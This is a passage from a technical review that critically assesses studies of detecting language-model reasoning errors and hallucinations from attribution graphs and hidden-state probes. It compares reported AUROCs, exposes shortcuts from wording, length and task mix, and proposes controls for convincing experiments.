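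The researchers also plotted the summary vectors in two dimensions. Wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. The researchers call the surrounding region, which contained only correct steps, a "zone of computational integrity". But GSM8K had 14 correct steps for every wrong one, and a larger sample usually covers a wider area even when both samples come from the same distribution.

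### Transfer between tasks

A classifier trained on one kind of problem was of little use on another:

| Training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best untrained baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

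Of the six transfers to a new task, only the one from arithmetic to Boolean expressions beat the best baseline. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, but the score on Boolean expressions was still 0.107 below the specialised classifier's. This shows that one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but not that it would recognise a new kind, because the training mixture included every task in the test.

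Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors have different signatures in different tasks. Differences in the tasks' text could also explain this result, since a node-count threshold that works for a short Boolean expression may not work for a word problem.

### Two corrected errors

To test whether their findings were causal, the researchers intervened on two errors. In one, Llama multiplied too early while evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). CRV flagged this step as an error and identified an unusually high activation in a late layer. In the graph, the researchers found a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the error and set this feature to zero. Llama then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

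The other expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). Llama correctly got 41 for the brackets, then treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. This time, the researchers increased the activation of a multiplication feature. Llama multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

In these two prompts, changing one feature changed the next step and the answer. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so we can't tell how often this works. It also doesn't compare the result with suppressing another active feature. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the output, so setting it to zero may have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less probable. Any reason for the early multiplication would lie in the layers before the last one.

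The explanation also came from the named feature rather than from the 55 or so graph statistics, none of which is specific to multiplication. The classifier indicated that a step was suspicious and that high activations mattered, and a person then inspected the graph and worked out what the feature meant. One correction weakened a multiplication feature and the other strengthened one, so high activity in such a feature is not a general sign of error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier uses totals and averages and ignores most of what the individual features mean.

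A test of the statistics themselves would have to change one of them, such as the graph's density, without changing what the active features mean. It is hard to see how to do that.

### Cost

Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument, not a practical monitor. They trained the transcoders on 32 high-end graphics processors, and CRV needs a separate graph for every reasoning step. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a graph takes seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. At 30 seconds each, graphs for all 291,000 steps in the three datasets would take one processor about 100 days. A probe needs no graph, because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway.

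### Later classifiers built on attribution graphs

The closest successor, *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), detects wrong lines of computer code. It computes nearly the same statistics for programs written by Gemma 2 2B. AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, compared with 0.51, 0.58 and 0.59 for the best baselines. All the baselines were untrained, so they did not include a hidden-state probe. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored only 0.53 to 0.62.

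The labels may have made the task easier. The researchers told GPT-4o, which judged the code, to treat a line that violated the task's requirements and every line after it as wrong. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong, and the classifier can estimate a line's position from the number of active features. This could also explain why AUROC rose from about 0.80 for 10-line programs to almost 0.92 for 30-line ones, a rise that He and colleagues attribute to richer internal activity. They also corrected a faulty binary search by suppressing one feature, but this was again a single chosen example.

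Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied answers based on retrieved documents in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. They merged all the features at each token into one node and compared 500 correct with 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three datasets. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more connections and less influence concentrated in a single node. A neural network that combined the graph with these statistics was about 11.5% more accurate at judging whether answers were right than Llama was when prompted to judge its own. But the nodes are tokens, so the length of an answer also affects its graph, and the comparison included no baseline for length.

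The researchers then changed the attention weights to match the pattern they had found in correct answers, with more attention within the question and less to the documents in early layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions, a net gain of about 34 correct answers. They appear to have found the pattern and tested the change on the same questions, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

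The signal was weaker for a model that answers questions about images. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) used five graph statistics to distinguish 100 hallucinated answers from 50 correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.68. Some differences were tiny, such as the average path length, which was 3.14 nodes for correct answers and 3.13 for hallucinated ones.

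The transcoder features were also hard to link to single words. Only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to just one token. That isn't a problem in itself, because a feature for a broad concept such as "animal" should respond to many words. But 45 features responded to every token in the sample, so they don't help explain any particular answer.

*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares its graphs with a text-only baseline, a control that the attribution-graph studies lack. Its graphs are of a different kind, connecting neurons whose activity is correlated. The baseline averages the word vectors of the question and answer. The graphs detected hallucinations better than the baseline in all three models tested, but averaging word vectors ignores word order, so a stronger text classifier might do as well as the graphs.

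Even if the graphs can separate right answers from wrong ones, they may not show what kind of failure occurred. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures in instruction following, coding and mathematics, with detailed graphs for 23 of them. Some patterns were consistent, such as which layers mattered most, but no single structural measure sorted the failures into clear groups.

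## Do the features measure the computation or the text?

Running a language model twice on the same text gives the same hidden states, attention weights and router choices, apart from tiny rounding differences. A classifier of summary vectors is therefore also a classifier of texts, and it may succeed by recovering a text's topic, length or wording. For example, if a model often makes mistakes about obscure chess players, a classifier can predict many of its errors just by recognising the topic.

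The record could still contain information that the text doesn't, because it also depends on the model's weights. The weights determine which facts the model has stored, so two models can process the same question and differ in whether they can answer it. Showing that a classifier uses this kind of information is difficult. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that hallucination detection can become a reading comprehension task when the classifier has both the question and the finished answer.

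### Datasets that put the answer in the prompt

*PARALLAX* compares 22 detectors on six datasets, using 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It tests all 22 detectors only on Llama 3.3 70B. In four of the datasets, the model's input contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, it contains a single answer that a model wrote freely. Human experts labelled the RAGTruth answers, and a model judge labelled those in HaluBench.

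To measure how much the wording gives away, the study uses a text-similarity score called TxtEmb:

s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

TF-IDF turns a text into a vector with one entry per word. An entry is larger if its word is frequent in that text and rare in others. The table shows AUROCs for TxtEmb and some of the detectors with Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA is logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at one layer, DRIFT is a probe on differences between layers, and PRISM is another supervised probe. MIND and HaloScope need no hallucination labels. The activation-variance classifier measures how much hidden states vary over ten sampled answers.

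| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
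| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The best evidence that the prompts inflate the scores comes from rerunning DRIFT on HaluEval. When the model wrote its own answers and the prompt no longer contained the correct answer, AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

The study's summary does not match its table. It gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, but the table also has values of 0.78 and 0.39. It describes label-free methods as near chance on HaluBench, but several of them scored 0.67. The paper also reports two different AUROCs for DRIFT on MedHallu, 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in a table of checks.

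A more basic problem with TxtEmb is that it needs the reference answer. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the reference is "Canberra" and the wrong answer is "Sydney". The wrong answer has a similarity of 0 to the reference and the right answer has a similarity of 1, so the score separates them perfectly, even though nobody could tell from the word "Sydney" alone that the answer is wrong. The formula also gives one number per pair of answers rather than one per answer, so it is unclear how the correct answers got their scores.

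The comparison is fair when the prompt contains the correct answer, because attention heads can compare the response with that answer. HaluBench prompts don't contain the correct answer, so the 0.77 there is weak evidence of what a text-only detector could achieve. A fair text-only baseline would be trained on questions and answers without references, and tested on new questions.

### Whether differences between layers help

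DRIFT averages the hidden states over the response at four layers, located at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth. For each of the six pairs of layers, it takes the difference between the two averages, the length of that difference and the cosine between the averages. With hidden states of 8,192 numbers, this gives 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 inputs for logistic regression.

Only three of the six vectors are independent. For example, the difference between the first and third layers equals the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third.

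The study tests whether subtraction helps by comparing its features with DRIFT-concat, which joins the averages from the layers at 60%, 70% and 80% instead of subtracting them. On HaluBench, the two versions had almost the same average AUROC over the 12 models, 0.879 with differences and 0.883 without. On TruthfulQA, the version without differences was better in all 12 models, with an average of 0.718 compared with 0.669, so subtraction lost useful information there. Damirchi and colleagues' comparison of raw states and displacements was inconclusive.

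The depth of the layer mattered more. With a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC on HaluBench rose from 0.741 at 20% of the depth to 0.898 at 85%. The text is the same at both depths, so the improvement must come from what the model computes between them. But the model may just be reading and understanding a finished answer, which any capable model could do.

### Why detectors fail on new data

HaluBench covers several domains, and mixing domains or tasks can also create a shortcut. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports one in RAGTruth. RAGTruth contains answers from six language models on three tasks: answering questions about passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data.

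ReDeEP is a detector that combines attention to the source with a measure of how much the feedforward blocks change the model's prediction. On answers from Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.732 for the three tasks together, but only 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for business descriptions when each task was taken separately.

The overall score is higher because the tasks have different error rates. In the test set, 123 of Llama-2-7B's 150 business descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 52 of 150 answers to questions and 51 of 150 summaries. A rule that flags every business description catches 123 of the 226 errors (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct answers (12.1%). For a yes-or-no rule,

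AUROC = (1 + R − F) / 2

where R is the share of errors caught and F the false positive rate. The rule therefore scores 0.712 without using any information about the individual answer. That is close to ReDeEP's score and above the 0.704 that ReDeEP's designers had reported for SAPLMA. A linear probe on the last layer recognised the business prompts perfectly, so a detector based on hidden states can easily learn the same rule.

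Dubanowska and colleagues then trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions from SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset:

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
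| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |

All five fell to near chance. ReDeEP's score dropped similarly when the researchers tuned it on a different dataset from the one they tested it on. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.622 on the Dolly dataset when they tuned it there, and 0.501 with settings from RAGTruth.

The collapse may be less complete than it looks. Some of the AUROCs appear to come from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores, because the autoencoder classifier's AUROC is exactly 0.5 in several tests where it flagged every answer. A classifier can still rank answers usefully after its threshold has stopped fitting the data, but an AUROC computed from verdicts wouldn't show this. SAPLMA also flagged every SQuAD answer, but its AUROC was 0.552, so that figure must come from scores. The labelling also changed, from human annotators for RAGTruth to a Llama model for SQuAD.

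Some features also remain predictive on new data. Binkowski and colleagues' attention features stayed above chance when transferred between five question-answering datasets. *Grounding Probes* trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval, where AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for questions, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. The kind of task seems to matter a lot, since scores for summaries fell even though RAGTruth contains them.

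### Two opposite results on RAGTruth

On RAGTruth itself, *Grounding Probes* reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, while DRIFT and SAPLMA scored 0.47 and 0.46 in *PARALLAX*. All of these detectors apply logistic regression to hidden states. The main differences are in how much data they had and how they controlled overfitting:

| | DRIFT in *PARALLAX* | *Grounding Probes* |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers | about 400 | 15,090 |
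| Test answers | about 100 | 2,700 |
| Inputs to the classifier | 49,164 | 512 |
| Depth of the layers | 60% to 85% | 50% to 58% |

Overfitting is the most likely explanation. Even with 15,090 training answers, a probe on all 5,120 hidden-state entries of Qwen2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training data and only 0.801 on the test data. Reducing the entries to 512 principal components raised the test score to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked at least as well. DRIFT had almost ten times as many inputs and about a fortieth of the training data.

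The choice of layer probably explains less. Using the final layer instead of the best one lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078. The small test set also adds noise. If *PARALLAX* tested on 100 RAGTruth answers, a detector that guessed at random would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, a range that includes nearly all of the paper's RAGTruth results.

The higher scores are also partly due to mixing answers from different tasks and models. Error rates ranged from 18% to 64% across the three tasks, and from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B across the six models that wrote the answers. Scoring each task separately and averaging the results lowered the best probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.859. Doing the same for each model gave 0.857. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's score by 0.013. So these shortcuts explain only a small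 part of the gap, and *PARALLAX* is wrong to present RAGTruth as a dataset on which such detectors cannot work.

However, a text classifier came close to the probes. LettuceDetect, a model with 396 million parameters trained on the same annotations, scored 0.864 from the text alone. The best probe, which used a language model with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.030 higher (95% interval 0.015 to 0.045). A larger text classifier might close the gap. Averaging the two detectors' outputs raised the score to 0.924, so they make partly different mistakes.

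### Detection by a second model

In *Grounding Probes*, the answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models, but the hidden states came from four other models (three from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama 3.1 8B). These four processed the source, the question and the finished answer in one forward pass, so anything the probes detected about an answer must have been present in the text.

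The *PARALLAX* tests on RAGTruth probably worked the same way. Human annotators labelled only the answers of RAGTruth's original six models, and *PARALLAX* tested twelve different models. Its low scores on RAGTruth are therefore weak evidence that models' internals contain no information about their own errors.

The probe also worked on answers by authors who were not in its training data. When the researchers removed one author's answers from that data, the AUROC on those answers changed by about 0.02 at most. The researchers also asked the same four models directly whether any part of the answer lacked support. The models' replies were far less informative than their hidden states, with AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers used a single untuned prompt, so better prompting could raise these scores.

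Earlier work had found that detecting hallucinations in a text doesn't require the hidden states of the model that wrote it. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B detected hallucinations in text from a different model, with no significant difference between the two sizes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested five models on each other's texts, and AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score for a model's own text.

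Gupta and Buscaldi found that a classifier could locate the token where a hallucination begins slightly better from a smaller model's hidden states than from those of the model that wrote the text. They ran SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on answers written by Mistral-7B. The best classifier on SmolLM2's hidden states had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best one on Mistral's and 0.005 for guessing.

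This is weak evidence that the second model was better, because the test set had only 57 starting points and each classifier was trained once. With two simpler classifiers, Mistral's own states did better. In a separate check on SmolLM2's own text, a random set of layers matched the selected ones on most measures, so the selected layers may have no special role in hallucination.

These studies imply that much of the detectable signal is in the finished text, and that hidden states encode that text usefully. This can make a probe valuable, because one detector can then work for many models, including commercial ones. But a probe's success is not evidence that it has captured how the model produced the answer.

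### What a model's own hidden states add

Even when a second model succeeds, the hidden states of the model that wrote the text may hold extra information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They recorded hidden states at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. They then used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, from either that model's hidden states or another model's.

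On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict its success better than another model's hidden states did. The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so if Gemma's hidden states predict whether Gemma will succeed, they also predict Llama's success most of the time.

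They therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the competing sources, the three original models had an advantage of between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC. This advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts. A model's own states had no advantage on mathematics.

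This is the most direct evidence that hidden states contain information specific to the model that answers, but the selection of questions exaggerates the practical value of that information. Where Gemma succeeded and Llama failed, any sign of success in Gemma's states misleads a probe that uses them to predict Llama's result. The full test sets better represent the ordinary questions a user would need to judge, and on those sets a model's own states were no better than the other model's.

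### Predicting errors before the model states an answer

Another way to reduce the role of the finished text is to make the prediction while the model is still reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. A looped model applies the same layers several times to each token, and this one runs its 48 layers four times. The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

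In earlier versions of the study, the hidden states came from all the text before the line with the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the answers stated the correct conclusion before that line, so a probe could have checked the stated conclusion. For the new test, Kirin used the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded every case where an automatic check found an answer in those tokens. The probe's input was 24,576 numbers from three layers on all four loops.

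On 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities of the 48 tokens gave 0.515, which is close to chance. The probe therefore detected information about the outcome that the token probabilities barely reflected, and it did so before the model had stated an outcome.

The visible text contained much of the same information. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.641 from the prompt and the same 48 tokens, and a fine-tuned text model, DeBERTa, scored 0.770. However, the comparison with DeBERTa depends on how the responses are labelled. When Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777.

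Question difficulty was another possible explanation. The length of the prompt and the number of proof steps alone scored 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new questions, all from the two hardest levels, and added six facts about each question to the baseline. The results for 735 test answers were:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 |
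| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of them | 0.734 |

The hidden states added 0.053 to the stronger baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't show whether the hidden states help once difficulty is known.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected more than difficulty, but a word-count classifier reached 75%. Both seem to have detected haste. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came earlier in the text, and in 52% of the others.

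The same comparison was inconclusive in two other tests. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on the GSM8K word problems and 57% on the logic questions with a related Ouro model. The positive result therefore comes from one model and one artificial task.

### Making the wording uninformative

A researcher can also design the test so that the wording doesn't reveal whether an answer is correct. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show why this is necessary in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. When a model with 4 billion parameters wrote its own conclusions to logic problems, ten surface features, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.818. The wrong answers were easy to recognise because they were often fragments or unfinished sentences.

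Models then judged conclusions written in advance. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and the other half had one change in meaning that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. A probe on its hidden states scored 0.964 on types of proof absent from the training data. Word overlap between premises and conclusion scored 0.759.

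Further controls show how much of the 0.964 score came from wording. With the premises removed from the input, a probe still scored 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions sounded odd by themselves. The best evidence that the probe used more than wording came from conclusions that used the same words in different roles, such as swapping who acted on whom. On these, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe must have relied on the relationship between the premises and the conclusion.

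A second task removed even these cues. The model had to judge whether an ant ended at a stated position after a series of moves. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone didn't indicate the answer, and a probe scored exactly 0.500 when the moves were left out. With the moves included, the probe scored 0.704 on paths of two or three moves and 0.581 on paths of four to six. Hidden states can therefore contain the result of a computation that can't be inferred from the wording alone, but only to the extent that the model can carry it out.

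That result may not require hidden states. On the logic task, the gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" already separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The model always answered "YES" because the gap was positive for every conclusion, though it was larger for valid ones. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the gap's. A study that compares a probe only with the model's written answer can therefore credit the hidden states with information that the output probabilities also contain.

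### Controls for a convincing study

A text-only baseline needs the same text as the probe and a classifier strong enough to use it. In Kirin's first experiment, the probe clearly beat word counts but not a fine-tuned text model. Ali and colleagues' scrambled stories and Avinash's balanced random routing rule out other explanations, but in both, the classifier can still use the words of the instructions. A second useful baseline replaces the hidden states of the model that wrote the text with another model's, which provide a strong representation of the text without the first model's computation.

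Length matching means comparing answers of similar length, as *Grounding Probes* did by dividing the answers into ten groups. Reporting the score that length alone achieves is less informative, because a probe could combine length with other cues. Where error rates differ between tasks or authors, answers should also be compared within the same task or author.

Sharma and colleagues compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The two answers still differ in wording, so the text-only baseline has to be tested on the same pairs. The comparison also needs enough questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and there are few of these when the model is accurate.

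To check whether the procedure can produce a good score from meaningless labels, the researcher has to shuffle the training labels and fit the classifier again. *PARALLAX* instead shuffled the labels of the test data and left the classifier unchanged. Any classifier would then score about 0.5 on average, so this test can't detect overfitting. Kirin trained probes on shuffled labels to pick the best of several candidate answers, and they were right 33% to 42% of the time, although guessing would give 28%. Kirin didn't find the cause, and therefore compared each probe with a version of it trained on shuffled labels.

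A test on a new dataset should keep the whole detector fixed, including the layer, the threshold and any direction that came from labelled examples. It should report both how well the detector ranks examples and how accurate its yes-or-no verdicts are, since one can get worse without the other. The result is easier to interpret if the new data differ in only one respect. If the task, the answering model and the source of the labels all change together, a low score could be due to any of them.

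Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only a correlation. To test whether a feature affects the answer, researchers can change it during the forward pass and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Zhao and colleagues corrected two reasoning errors this way. Kirin tried to improve Ouro's answers by pushing hidden states along directions taken from probes, and by running extra loops on questions that a probe marked as hard. Neither method worked. The changes may have been too crude, so the failure doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. If an intervention did work, researchers would still need to compare it with equally large changes in random directions and count the correct answers it made wrong.
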